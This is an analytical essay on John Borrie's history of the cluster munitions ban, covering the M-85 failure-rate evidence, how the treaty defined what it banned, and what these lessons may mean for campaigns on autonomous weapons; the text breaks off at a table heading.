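# John Borrie's History of the Cluster Munitions Ban and Its Lessons for Autonomous Weapons

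## The book, the treaty and the campaign on autonomous weapons

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens to scatter many small explosive charges, known as submunitions, over an area. On 30 May 2008, in Dublin, 107 states adopted a treaty banning such weapons, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, after fifteen months of talks known as the Oslo Process. Norway started the talks outside the usual United Nations forum, and the United States, Russia and China stayed away. John Borrie, a researcher who sat in on the talks, recounts the history of the ban in *Unacceptable Harm*, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in 2009.

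Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons now look to the cluster munitions ban as a model. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. How well the model fits depends on how the burden of proof moved from critics of cluster munitions to their owners, how negotiators settled what counted as a cluster munition, and why a group of states went outside the established forum.

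### The weapon and the established forum

The cover of Borrie's book shows a submunition from a French artillery shell, the "Ogre". One shell carries 63 of them, each weighing 244 grams. They land across an area of 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, depending on the range, or roughly one and a half to two and a half football pitches.

Cluster munitions harm civilians in two ways. During an attack, they explode across a wide area and endanger everyone in it, soldier or civilian. Afterwards, submunitions that failed to explode remain in villages, orchards and fields, where they can kill anyone who disturbs them, even decades after the war. In 2008 Laos was still the most contaminated country in the world, more than thirty years after the bombing of South-East Asia had stopped.

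The proposals of the 1970s focused mainly on how cluster munitions affected combatants at the time of use. Few countries had the weapon then, and evidence was hard to gather. By the 2000s, unexploded submunitions had caused civilian casualties that researchers could document, and Borrie treats this later evidence as central to the case for a ban.

The established forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva to negotiate limits on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so one member can block an agreement. The largest users and producers of cluster munitions all took part. In Borrie's account, discussion there centred on the weapon's supposed military usefulness, and the diplomats involved had little direct experience of its effects. The Oslo Process belonged to another tradition, humanitarian disarmament, which judges weapons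 by the harm they do to people more than by their use to states. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman, 2018) traces that tradition to the mid-1990s and the Ottawa Process, the talks outside standing UN bodies that produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

### How Borrie came to write the history

Borrie worked in disarmament before he wrote the history of the ban. He was deputy head of New Zealand's disarmament mission in Geneva from 1999 to 2002, and he worked in the mines and arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) before he joined UNIDIR. In 2003 he wrote a survey of explosive remnants of war (unexploded and abandoned munitions) for Landmine Action, a British organisation that later campaigned for the cluster munitions ban.

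The book began as a proposal to the Norwegian foreign ministry in 2007. Borrie said at the launch that nobody had written a connected narrative of the landmine ban for a wide audience and that memories fade, so he wanted someone to record the cluster munition talks as they happened. Norway agreed to fund the book while the talks could still have collapsed.

He recorded more than 90 interviews with survivors and their families, clearance workers, soldiers, diplomats, politicians and campaigners. Most date from 2008, some from within weeks of the Dublin conference. He also had his own notes and hundreds of hours of audio from the meetings, and the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), the alliance of non-governmental organisations that campaigned for the ban, let him listen to its internal discussions. Few arms control negotiations have been written about so soon by someone who was there and had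 this much access.

Borrie acknowledges some of the drawbacks of his position. When he checked his memories of events, he found that some were skewed or wrong. Some sources spoke only on condition of anonymity, so certain quotations have no reference. He wrote fast and thought it almost certain that the book contained errors. Norway, which started the Oslo Process, also paid for this history of it, though Borrie says the Norwegians left him alone and nothing in the book suggests otherwise. A Norwegian diplomat chaired the Geneva launch, and two of the four speakers were leaders of the CMC.

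Less obviously, the history is thinner on those who stayed away from the treaty than on the people who made it, where it is at its best. The list of interviewees attached to Borrie's doctoral thesis at the University of Bradford, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012), includes British, French, German and Canadian officials, so he did hear from governments that had fought for exceptions. It includes no officials from the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Pakistan. He also usually could not attend the private meetings of the Core Group, the small set of states that steered the process, or of the Like-minded, a loose group including several US allies that wanted exclusions from the ban or protection for joint operations.

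The thesis partly remedies this by drawing on roughly 60 US State Department cables that WikiLeaks had released since 2010, which gave Borrie a view of American policy that he had lacked in 2009. He thinks they support the charge that Washington built up "interoperability" as an issue to slow its allies down. Interoperability is the ability of a treaty member's forces to operate alongside an ally that still uses the banned weapon. He treats the cables with care because they are a fraction of the traffic and come from only one department.

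The larger purpose of the thesis is theoretical. Neorealism, an influential school in the study of international relations, holds that over time the pattern of outcomes between states follows the distribution of military and economic strength. On that view, a ban that the strongest military powers opposed is a temporary exception. Borrie argues that this fails to explain how the treaty came about, because it takes what states want as given, and in this case what they wanted changed. Officials learned what the weapons did in the field, and governments that thought of themselves as responsible humanitarian powers found it increasingly hard to reconcile their stockpiles with that self-image. He calls the affair "a contest over meaning", while granting that calculations of power were also present. He declines to guess who coined the phrase "unacceptable harm", why Japan reversed its position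 between mid-2007 and mid-2008, or what exactly led the British prime minister to accept the treaty during the negotiations.

### From the first proposals to Dublin

In 1974 Sweden and six other countries proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster munitions, but found little support. The CCW made no progress on the weapon in the two decades after 1980. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 showed that states could negotiate a ban outside the CCW. Non-governmental organisations launched the CMC in November 2003, and Belgium banned cluster munitions at home in early 2006. That summer Israel fought a 34-day war with Hizbullah in Lebanon, and in the last few days Israeli forces fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon on a massive scale. When a CCW review conference in November failed to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. On 23 February 2007, 46 of the 49 states present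 committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without specifying which ones. Further conferences followed in Lima, with 67 states, in Vienna in December 2007, with 138, and in Wellington in February 2008. States negotiated the treaty in Dublin from 19 to 30 May. Ninety-four states signed it in Oslo that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

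### Why the ban succeeded, according to Borrie

In his last chapter Borrie picks out seven features of the Oslo Process that might help to explain its success.

- Participants started from what the weapon did to people. Norway's delegation summed up the approach as "disarmament as humanitarian action".
- The case rested on research and field experience. There was less systematic data at the outset than there had been on landmines a decade earlier, and some of what existed was a by-product of landmine work, but it kept accumulating.
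- The burden of proof shifted. From about April 2007 states that owned cluster munitions increasingly had to show that their models did not cause unacceptable harm, and a report on how one modern submunition, the M-85, had performed in Lebanon made that much harder.
- Governments worked with campaigners and international organisations, which often held the real expertise on the weapon's effects. Countries that had suffered from cluster munitions, among them Laos, Lebanon, Afghanistan and Serbia, sided with the "Tee-total" states, which wanted a ban with no exclusions.
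- Urgency met a goal simple enough to explain in public. The Lebanon war supplied much of the urgency, but Norway and the CMC had fixed their broad aims early.
- The process drew legitimacy from its breadth. That took effort, since a small group of states was in charge at the beginning.
- Individuals mattered. Many of them had worked together on the landmine ban and trusted one another. Survivors mattered as well: in Dublin a group of them met regularly with delegations that had reservations about a full ban.

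The attention to human impact, the field research and the shift in the burden of proof seem to be parts of one development, since owners of the weapon had to defend it only once somebody had collected the evidence. Borrie does not try to separate them. He writes that identifying distinctive features is far easier than ranking them or arranging them as causes and effects.

In his interviews, Borrie found that people's explanations of how the ban came about tended to reflect their own roles. Campaigners who had lobbied governments often thought lobbying was the key, and some diplomats thought their own exploits were. Some people saw the Lebanon war as the decisive catalyst, while others did not. Borrie suspects he has the same bias and doesn't claim his account is definitive.

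Borrie also argues that ranking causes leaves too little room for luck, quoting the military historian Hew Strachan's line that history turned into political science "makes a casualty of contingency". The Lebanon war was one such contingency. Another may have been British domestic politics in the first week at Dublin, which might have made a successful treaty irresistible to ministers in London. Borrie leaves open how much these events affected the outcome, but he insists that opportunism would have achieved little without people who had been preparing since well before 2006.

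Borrie is wary of using one ban as a model for another. He warns that anyone who looks at cluster munitions only through the landmine ban will tend to see what they want to see. The same must be true of anyone who looks at autonomous weapons through the ban on cluster munitions. One senior diplomat from the Like-minded states told him that the Oslo Process was an example to avoid. The diplomat called it "a hell of a gamble" that was probably justified by the urgency of the problem but could easily have gone wrong. Borrie takes a milder view and sees a place for both standing forums and free-standing initiatives, provided they have a reasonable chance of protecting civilians better.

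In November 2008, before he finished the book, Borrie put the question of transferable lessons to about 35 diplomats, UN officials, campaigners, field workers and researchers at a two-day meeting in Glion, Switzerland. They discussed what the landmine and cluster munition bans could offer to other work on arms. Borrie (2008), writing that same week, concluded little more than that such conversations were too rare. The fuller summary that he and three colleagues published in UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (2009) reports that most participants thought some key elements could be adapted for use elsewhere. It was "not easy to determine" which ones, however, and copying some of them might be undesirable. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, as Borrie explained, so readers cannot tell whether a given doubt came from a campaigner or from a government.

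The doubts about small arms are the most instructive part of the summary. Police forces and armies need guns, and many countries accept private ownership, so the presumption that guns are legitimate would be hard to reverse. Some participants questioned whether the data supported a strong enough humanitarian case. The view that existing forums had failed was not widely shared, and the problem covered too many issues for campaigners to make one clear demand. Cluster munitions did not face these obstacles, and it is reasonable to ask whether any other weapon would.

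The Glion summary does not list autonomous weapons among its subjects. Borrie also did not include them among the follow-on efforts he named in 2012, which included the arms trade, explosive weapons in towns and nuclear disarmament. Other people extended the lessons to autonomous weapons. The closest the Glion summary comes is a general remark that, with new weapons technologies continually emerging, singling out one category after another might not be sustainable, and more preventive approaches were needed.

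Margarita Petrova, a political scientist in Barcelona, offers a view from outside the process. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that non-governmental organisations opened decisions about the use of force to public debate, when previously only commanders and arms control diplomats had discussed them. "Immanent critique" means testing a practice against the standards its defenders already profess. Campaigners tested military arguments against the existing laws of war and showed that they fell short, without attacking war as such. Petrova rejects both the realist claim that only militarily useless weapons get banned and the charge from critical scholars that such treaties merely legitimise war and American dominance. In her reading, the treaties restrained US policy and undermined its legitimacy.

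Borrie's account of governments caught between their self-image and their stockpiles describes much the same pressure as Petrova's, but he is more guarded about how much campaigners achieved. He argues in the thesis that there would have been no Oslo Process without them, but that they did not cause the treaty by themselves. Once states at Dublin had firm preferences and a workable bargain in sight, he argues, outsiders could do little to move them. Petrova notes that some of the favourable literature on humanitarian disarmament comes from authors engaged in the campaigns, and she cites a later article by Borrie, on nuclear weapons, as an example. Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, criticises the conventional view that the landmine and cluster munition bans demonstrate what global civil society can do.

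### The campaign on autonomous weapons

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. The campaign's *First year of campaigning* lists the organisations as Article 36, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that had been calling for action since 2009. A month later Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against what they called fully autonomous weapons. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013.

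Within about six months, the members of the CCW had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to do so. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit the campaign with putting weapon autonomy on the UN's arms control agenda.

Borrie's interviewees for his history included Mary Wareham, Steve Goose and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who all became leading figures in the campaign. Wareham was its first coordinator. Goose, director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, had co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and been a key figure in the CMC. RTTNews' *Global campaign to stop killer robots launched* quoted him at the London launch calling for the rejection of such weapons as "repugnant to the public conscience". A photograph published by Human Rights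 Watch shows that Docherty, a researcher there, also attended the launch. Human Rights Watch is the main organisational link between the campaigns. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, it coordinated the new campaign from 2012 to 2021 and also chairs the landmine and cluster munition coalitions. Mines Action Canada, a member of the steering committee from the start, had also campaigned against cluster munitions.

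According to Docherty and colleagues, Wareham told a Harvard conference in 2018 that the campaign's founders had applied the lessons of earlier efforts and concluded that they needed "a coordinated campaign with one voice and one goal". The goal was to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. She described the underlying aim as keeping human control over a weapon's critical functions. This is now usually called "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand and control each attack well enough to be responsible for it.

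The CMC first called for a moratorium and only later demanded a ban. Borrie found that Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada were among the members who had feared, before the Oslo Process began, that the coalition would lose its credibility with governments if it asked for a comprehensive ban. In 2012 the same two organisations helped to found a campaign that asked for a comprehensive ban from the start. The campaign, which now has more than 300 member organisations, has since moved away from that demand. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* calls for a treaty that would prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons.

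People who worked on more than one campaign brought experience and contacts in foreign ministries, much as veterans of the landmine campaign had done for the Oslo Process. But participants at the 2018 conference observed that the disarmament campaigns involved many of the same people, who often went to the same governments and funders. They worried about using the same tactics on quite different problems, and one warned that humanitarian disarmament should not run like a "wind-up machine".

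## Evidence of harm and the burden of proof

In the CCW talks of 2002 and 2003, delegations were negotiating a protocol on explosive remnants of war in general, and anyone who wanted rules on cluster munitions had to show that they were a special problem. As Borrie describes it, most of the experts there thought the bad submunitions were old, air-dropped types that left many duds (submunitions that fail to explode). They considered newer designs good, or at least improvable, and saw no need for separate rules on them. As late as March 2006, an Australian legal expert, Timothy McCormack, advised the CCW that existing humanitarian law was adequate as long as states carried it out. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch disagreed, but the burden of proof was still on them.

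By December 2007, the burden of proof had shifted to the owners of cluster munitions. One submunition, the Israeli M-85, contributed a lot to this shift because its owners had made a claim about it that other people could check.

### The one per cent claim

Israel Military Industries designed the M-85 to avoid the high failure rates of American submunitions. It weighs 292 grams, and a 155 mm artillery shell holds 49 of them. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) explain how it works in *M85*. They were a former British bomb disposal officer, a Norwegian defence scientist and a policy adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines.

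The shell opens a few hundred metres above the ground, and its spin throws the submunitions outwards. As each one falls, a ribbon unscrews a striker, and the spin then moves a slide into the armed position. The same movement lights a slow-burning delay. The submunition should explode when it hits the ground. If it does not, the delay acts as a back-up, called the self-destruct mechanism, and should set it off 15 seconds after ignition, usually five to seven seconds after landing.

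Manufacturers and several governments put the M-85 submunition's failure rate below 1%. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%, and their artillery fired 102,802 M-85s, mostly around Basra. Norway told the CCW in July 2004 that it would accept a failure rate of no more than 1% for any submunition, in any climate or terrain, and it believed that its own artillery shells met the limit. The Norwegian forces called these shells "cargo ammunition" and maintained until 2006 that they were not cluster munitions. That year Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid and Tormod Strand, a journalist at the national broadcaster, established that they were, and that one of the two types contained M-85s under a German name. In June the defence minister suspended use of the shells until the army had retested them.

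Richard Moyes of Landmine Action asked the officials preparing the tests why the limit was 1% and not 2%, and what analysis had led them to choose it. A later critique, which Borrie quotes, suggested that 1% was simply the lowest rate producers could reasonably reach on a test range. Even that was optimistic, since British tests in 2005 had given a rate of 2.3%, a figure Landmine Action obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

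In September 2006 the Norwegians fired 192 shells from 17 to 21 kilometres away onto a purpose-built field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded every detonation. The weather was perfect and the ammunition was in excellent condition. Of the 9,408 submunitions, 104 (1.11%) failed.

### Duds in southern Lebanon

By then clearance workers in southern Lebanon were finding unexploded M-85s in large numbers. Submunitions of all types accounted for 215 of the 261 civilian casualties from unexploded ordnance there between the August 2006 ceasefire and the end of September 2008. Most of the submunitions that Israel fired were older American models, so the M-85 can have caused only some of this harm. Early reports about the M-85 also need to be read with care, because Israel had fired an almost identical submunition without the self-destruct mechanism, and clearance teams called both M-85s.

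Ove Dullum, the defence scientist, travelled to Lebanon in October 2006. On his first day he argued about the failure rate with Chris Clark, head of the UN mine action centre in Tyre. Dullum said thorough tests had shown a rate of about 1%, and Clark said it was much higher. They went out to look, and Dullum told Borrie that he "had to admit that Chris was right".

Dullum presented his early findings in April 2007 at an ICRC meeting in Montreux of about 90 people, including officials from the United States, Russia, China and Israel. He put the failure rate in Lebanon above 5%. When someone asked why Norway did not test under more realistic conditions, he replied that doing so regularly would leave the country with a big unexploded ordnance problem. Other participants pressed the owners of cluster munitions. A Swiss procurement official, asked why Switzerland trusted its own M-85s, could in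 the end say only that the Swiss had assembled them.

The states that owned cluster munitions did badly at Montreux, but they had not given up. Germany circulated a draft there that would have allowed "reliable" cluster munitions, those that failed at most 1% of the time, for another ten years.

The full M-85 study came out that December, at the Vienna conference. Clearance organisations had identified 107 places in Lebanon where either the M-85 or its lookalike had landed. King and colleagues verified 19 of them as M-85 sites, studied six in detail and reached a firm failure rate for three. At those three, a specially trained team searched on and below the surface. The researchers used empty casings and base parts to work out how many shells had opened there, multiplied by 49, the number of submunitions in each shell, and compared the result with the number of duds.

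| Setting | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British planning assumption, Iraq, 2003 | – | – | 0.74% |
| British tests, 2005 | – | – | 2.3% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site at Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

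The Lebanese figures come from only eight shells. They exclude shells that failed to open properly, which makes the figures lower than they might have been, since three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds.

Other features of the sample could push the figures up. The researchers learned of a site only if someone had found duds there, and Israel had released no totals to compare with. At one further site the Mines Advisory Group, another clearance organisation, estimated a rate of only 1.5–3%, though it had not finished searching and expected to find more duds. All the M-85s the researchers saw in Lebanon dated from 1990, making them older than those Norway and Britain had tested. The study was also not neutral, since Norway's foreign ministry paid for it and Østern was by then a co-chair of the CMC.

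The effect of site selection depends on how much reliability varied from strike to strike. If the true failure rate was 1% in every strike, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and looking only at shells that left at least one would raise the apparent rate to about 2.6%, still far below 10%. If reliability varied a lot, however, the worst strikes would be the most likely to be noticed, and 10% could be well above the Israeli average. King and colleagues say they did not set out to find an average. Their evidence is weak as an estimate of how M-85s performed across Lebanon, but strong against the claim on which the proposed exemption depended, that owners could count on a rate below 1% in combat.

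King and colleagues also explain why the self-destruct mechanism failed as a back-up to the impact fuze. It works only if the submunition has fully armed, and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuze. They count at least 20 things that can go wrong during arming, any of which disables both systems. Tests provide little information about this because they take place on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct mechanism is not needed.

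### Precaution

Borrie writes that the study "effectively won the burden of proof battle". The draft treaty that states discussed in Vienna already put the burden of proof on states that owned the weapons. It defined a cluster munition as any munition that releases explosive submunitions, then added "It does not mean the following" and left three blank lines. A state that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the others to list it there as an exception.

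France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that accurate and reliable cluster munitions were acceptable, citing the ICRC's call for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" ones. The ICRC's delegation replied that the phrase described almost every cluster munition in existence and was not a test for exempting some of them. Slovakia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom kept defending self-destruct mechanisms at the next conference, but Borrie thinks most participants found the argument untenable by then.

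This can be read as a form of precaution. When an activity threatens serious harm and knowledge is incomplete, precaution requires those who want to go ahead to show that it is acceptably safe. The Vienna draft put that burden on the weapons' owners, and the M-85 study made it hard to meet by casting doubt on the tests they would have used as proof.

The comparison with precaution has limits, because precaution usually concerns suspected harm, whereas cluster munitions had been killing civilians for decades. States knew what most types did and presumed that the newer ones would do the same until somebody showed otherwise. They did not need to agree that the weapon was useless, and Borrie stresses that there was no such consensus in Dublin.

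The burden of proof can shift back. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M-85 study in response to recent claims that the technology has improved. Its *Notice of Re-release* (2025) gives the example of the notice of withdrawal from Lithuania, which has left the treaty. The organisation maintains that no new submunition, on the market or in development, alters the study's main conclusions, but it offers no new field measurements. Its argument about scale does not depend on them. With a 10% failure rate, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, while the same missiles carrying 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500.

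### A model that may not fit

Autonomous weapons have no equivalent of the Lebanese record. Rosert and Sauer observed in 2020 that there were no images of victims and no data exposing a global crisis yet. They examined how far the campaign against autonomous weapons could succeed without such evidence by comparing it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They mention cluster munitions but did not include them as a case. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the campaign's founding organisations, so he is criticising a campaign whose aims he shares.

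They sort the conditions for success into three groups. The first concerns the issue. A campaign needs a simple, concrete and emotive account of the problem, and it helps to link this account to a rule that states already accept. The second concerns the actors, and includes winning over influential organisations, putting public pressure on governments, supplying expertise and building coalitions. The third concerns the institution, including who may take part and how it reaches decisions.

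The landmine campaign had data from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs. Its argument that mines strike civilians and soldiers indiscriminately rested on an established legal principle. More than a thousand organisations joined the campaign, and the Ottawa Process, led by Canada, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority.

On the second group, Rosert and Sauer find the campaign on autonomous weapons much like its predecessors, with experienced lobbyists and the support of many scientists. They find problems in the other two. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it produces no characteristic injury. "Killer robots" is a memorable phrase, but it makes the problem sound like science fiction and therefore less urgent. The legal argument is also weaker. An autonomous weapon does not necessarily break the rule against indiscriminate attack,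 and better technology might make it comply at least as well as a remotely operated weapon. As for the institution, only 30 states supported a ban in 2020, and no influential government had taken the lead as Norway had on cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer conclude that the campaign had copied a model that did not suit its subject.

Rosert and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to rely less on the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate and more on the claim that a machine violates human dignity by deciding to kill someone, however accurately it does so. Campaigners should also ask for a positive duty to keep meaningful human control, an idea the campaign had begun to adopt in 2019, and try to get the CCW to decide by majority vote before they consider leaving it. Rosert and Sauer do not claim to know which of their conditions matter most, and three cases are hardly enough to determine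 that.

The M-85 complicates the first piece of advice. Its owners, too, said that better engineering would remove the humanitarian objection. The M-85 was better engineered and failed less often in Lebanon than the American types, but it failed far more often there than in tests. This suggests that campaigners could ask for evidence from combat before they concede that technology will solve the problem, though it does not show that autonomous weapons will disappoint in the same way. Campaigners who argue from dignity give up the demand for such evidence, because their argument does not depend on how well the weapon performs.

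### Accidents that nobody intends

No text has turned up in which Borrie applies the lessons of the Oslo Process to autonomous weapons. He and 13 others took part in an expert meeting on these weapons in April 2016. UNIDIR published the paper associated with that meeting, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), under its own name, with a note that the participants did not necessarily endorse it.

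It starts from the view that diplomats had concentrated on who would be responsible when a machine selected a target, and had paid too little attention to machines acting in ways nobody intended. An accident here is a failure in which an autonomous weapon harms people nobody meant to harm, or causes harm at a time or place nobody intended.

UNIDIR draws its core argument from research on industrial disasters. In a complex system, many components share connections, so operators cannot easily tell which part is at fault when something goes wrong. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so a fault in one part passes straight to the next. In a system with both properties, a trivial error can spread before anyone understands what is happening. Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill all happened despite careful design, training and several layers of backup.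 UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be part of larger systems that are.

UNIDIR thinks the obvious remedy, putting a person in charge, is not enough on its own. Aerospace research has found that more automation can make the operator's job harder. The workload sometimes rises, and operators lose track of what the machine is doing, yet they must work it out and step in when there is very little time. The M-85's self-destruct mechanism depended on the same parts as the fuze it was supposed to back up. A supervisor whose only information comes from the weapon's own sensors is in a roughly similar position.

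The argument also applies to nuclear reactors and airliners, which most countries have decided to accept, and it does not show how often an autonomous weapon would fail or whether soldiers would do better. So it does not make the case for a ban. It does support putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapon, particularly since UNIDIR lists the impossibility of proper testing among the possible causes of failure. Norway had a number to test for cluster munitions, whereas supporters of autonomous weapons say that these will be more precise than existing weapons. Until someone states how precise, and in what conditions, there is no comparable claim to check.

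### Banning a weapon before it spreads

Limited evidence of victims may matter less if a weapon is easier to ban before armed forces come to rely on it, since a government that has not yet bought the weapon has less to lose. The history of cluster munitions gives this some support. Norway's forces had 53,000 artillery shells and defended them for years. Germany and the United Kingdom wanted transition periods in which they could keep weapons that the treaty would ban.

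Blinding lasers are the main precedent. The CCW banned them in October 1995, before armies had fielded them on any scale. An attempt to ban them in the 1970s had stalled, partly because lasers seemed futuristic next to napalm. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. The United States at first opposed a ban and later led the support for it, but it also secured a text that covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently.

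The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon without first counting its victims. But everyone already knew what blindness was, and the ICRC could describe the injury exactly. Nobody can describe the harm from autonomous weapons that exactly, because it depends on the gun or missile each one controls. It may also be late to ban them preventively. Rosert and Sauer classify the Harpy, a loitering munition already in service, as fully autonomous, and they point out that some defensive systems have engaged targets without human intervention for decades.

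Evidence of harm from autonomous weapons will be difficult to collect even as their use grows. In Lebanon, a trained searcher could identify an M-85 submunition by its fuze. But an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one, so the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. The records that would show this belong to the force that fired the weapon.

Investigators also have to separate autonomous attacks from AI-assisted targeting, in which software recommends a target and a person decides whether to strike. If a bad recommendation leads to civilian deaths, those deaths are evidence about the use of AI in war, but not about autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves. In 2016, UNIDIR doubted that this distinction would last. It warned that if software plays a large enough part in choosing targets and planning strikes before launch, a definition that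 covers only what happens from launch onward will miss some of the ways such systems can fail.

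## Defining what is banned

In his thesis, Borrie uses the term "define-and-ban" for how states decided which cluster munitions the Oslo Declaration's promise covered. States agree that weapons causing unacceptable harm must be banned, and they define the category broadly. Anyone who wants to keep a particular weapon then has to argue for an exclusion. The alternative was the CCW's approach of sorting good types from bad by technical features, which campaigners called splitting the category.

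The two methods could in principle produce the same list, but they lead to different results when states cannot agree on a weapon. That weapon stays legal if states split the category, but falls under the ban if they define and ban.

### How define-and-ban won

The CMC's steering committee argued about which cluster munitions the ban should cover at Kentwell Hall, an English country house, in January 2007. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada wanted to call for a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. Richard Moyes of Landmine Action and Thomas Nash, the coalition's coordinator, thought this would repeat the CCW's technical discussions and be hard to campaign on. The committee compromised on a call to prohibit cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, though according to Borrie's history for UNIDIR, nobody there seems to have liked it much.

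The dispute returned that autumn. A text for the Lima conference in May had banned cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, and the Like-minded states took this to mean that only some types would be banned. Nash and Moyes feared that the Core Group would give in to them. On 26 October Nash wrote to the group's members that define-and-ban would force states to produce better evidence for any exception. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition, also came to favour define-and-ban, but because the discussion needed a structure and the easiest one was to ask "what's out and what's in". Core Group diplomats later told Borrie that the lobbying had not significantly influenced them.

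The Vienna text followed the define-and-ban approach and dropped "unacceptable harm" from its main prohibition. It had three blank lines for exclusions, and by the end of the conference, uncontroversial items such as flares and smoke had filled two of them. Any state that wanted to exempt an explosive weapon had to do so under the third, paragraph 2(c).

The CCW was also trying to define cluster munitions, in consultations led by Russia. Its one-page draft of January 2008 contained 40 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording, and could be read in more than 50 ways (Borrie, 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*).

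Borrie argues that the ban would probably have been much weaker if negotiators in Dublin had used technical criteria to separate good weapons from bad. He writes that the Oslo Declaration put states on a "slippery slope" because once they accepted that some cluster munitions were unacceptable, they had to keep explaining why their own were different. Germany's 2007 proposal, which appears in his earlier history, complicates this argument. It split the category of cluster munitions, but after a ten-year transition it would have led to a ban quite similar to the final one. The way the ban was defined may have affected how soon owners had to give up weapons as much as which ones they lost.

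### MacKay's consultations in Dublin

MacKay had most of a week in Dublin to find wording for 2(c). He included the ICRC, UN agencies and campaigners in open consultations because he thought states found it easier to hold on to unhelpful positions in a closed room. He often asked Colin King, one of the researchers behind the M-85 study, for technical advice.

The Like-minded states proposed excluding from the ban weapons that carried few submunitions, that crews fired directly at a target, that destroyed or neutralised their own duds, or that used sensors to find targets. Borrie thinks most of these proposals were attempts by individual delegations to keep their own stockpiled weapons. This made the group hard to hold together, because wording that exempted one country's weapon often didn't exempt another's.

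Costa Rica, Kenya, Jamaica, Lebanon, Mexico and Zambia were among the most active Tee-total states, which opposed any exclusion. For them, even discussing the wording of one was a concession. MacKay kept acknowledging their position, then asked what an exclusion might look like if there were one. He told Borrie that the abstract idea "gradually assumed form and substance". The text he handed to the conference president on the Thursday still included a formal proposal to delete 2(c) altogether.

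MacKay questioned both sides. Before the conference, he told Borrie that he would also ask states that opposed an exclusion, "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" The burden of proof therefore did not lie entirely with the owners. The M-85's critics could answer him with evidence from Lebanon. Critics of a newer weapon with little or no combat record had no such evidence, which helped its owner.

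### The campaigners' revolt

On the Tuesday afternoon, four of the CMC's negotiators briefed their fellow campaigners on a Norwegian proposal. It would exclude from the ban any weapon that had fewer than ten submunitions, could engage a single target in a set area, and had electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Its supporters included Australia, Canada and France, which had earlier defended the M-85 and similar weapons. The negotiators were euphoric, but many campaigners were angry. A huge banner in their headquarters read "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes".

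Most of the campaigners were outside the negotiating room and relied on briefings and gossip. They had spent months helping Tee-total delegations argue against any exclusions, and now their own side seemed to have accepted one.

The negotiators reasoned that if they refused to discuss 2(c), the states that wanted broad exclusions would write it. Moyes argued in the consultations that the defining feature of a cluster munition is that it spreads explosive force across an area. This definition exempted a few sensor-equipped artillery shells but covered everything else under discussion. The morning after the briefing, Moyes and Nash went to hear the campaigners' criticism, and Nash put the statement he was about to deliver on a screen so that they could edit it together.

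That summer, Borrie wrote that the charge that the negotiators had given away too much "proved to be without merit". His account a year later was longer and more sympathetic to the campaigners. They were right that the position had changed, because the definition the CMC's experts had drafted in Belgrade the previous October made no exception for sensor-equipped submunitions. The negotiators still made a good bargain, since the text banned almost every weapon with submunitions that the participating states had in service.

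### The test in Article 2

Under the final treaty, a cluster munition is a conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Paragraph 2(c) excludes a munition that has five features "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A weapon that lacks even one of these features is banned.

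| Condition | SMArt 155 and BONUS | Sensor Fuzed Weapon | M-85 artillery shell |
|---|---|---|---|
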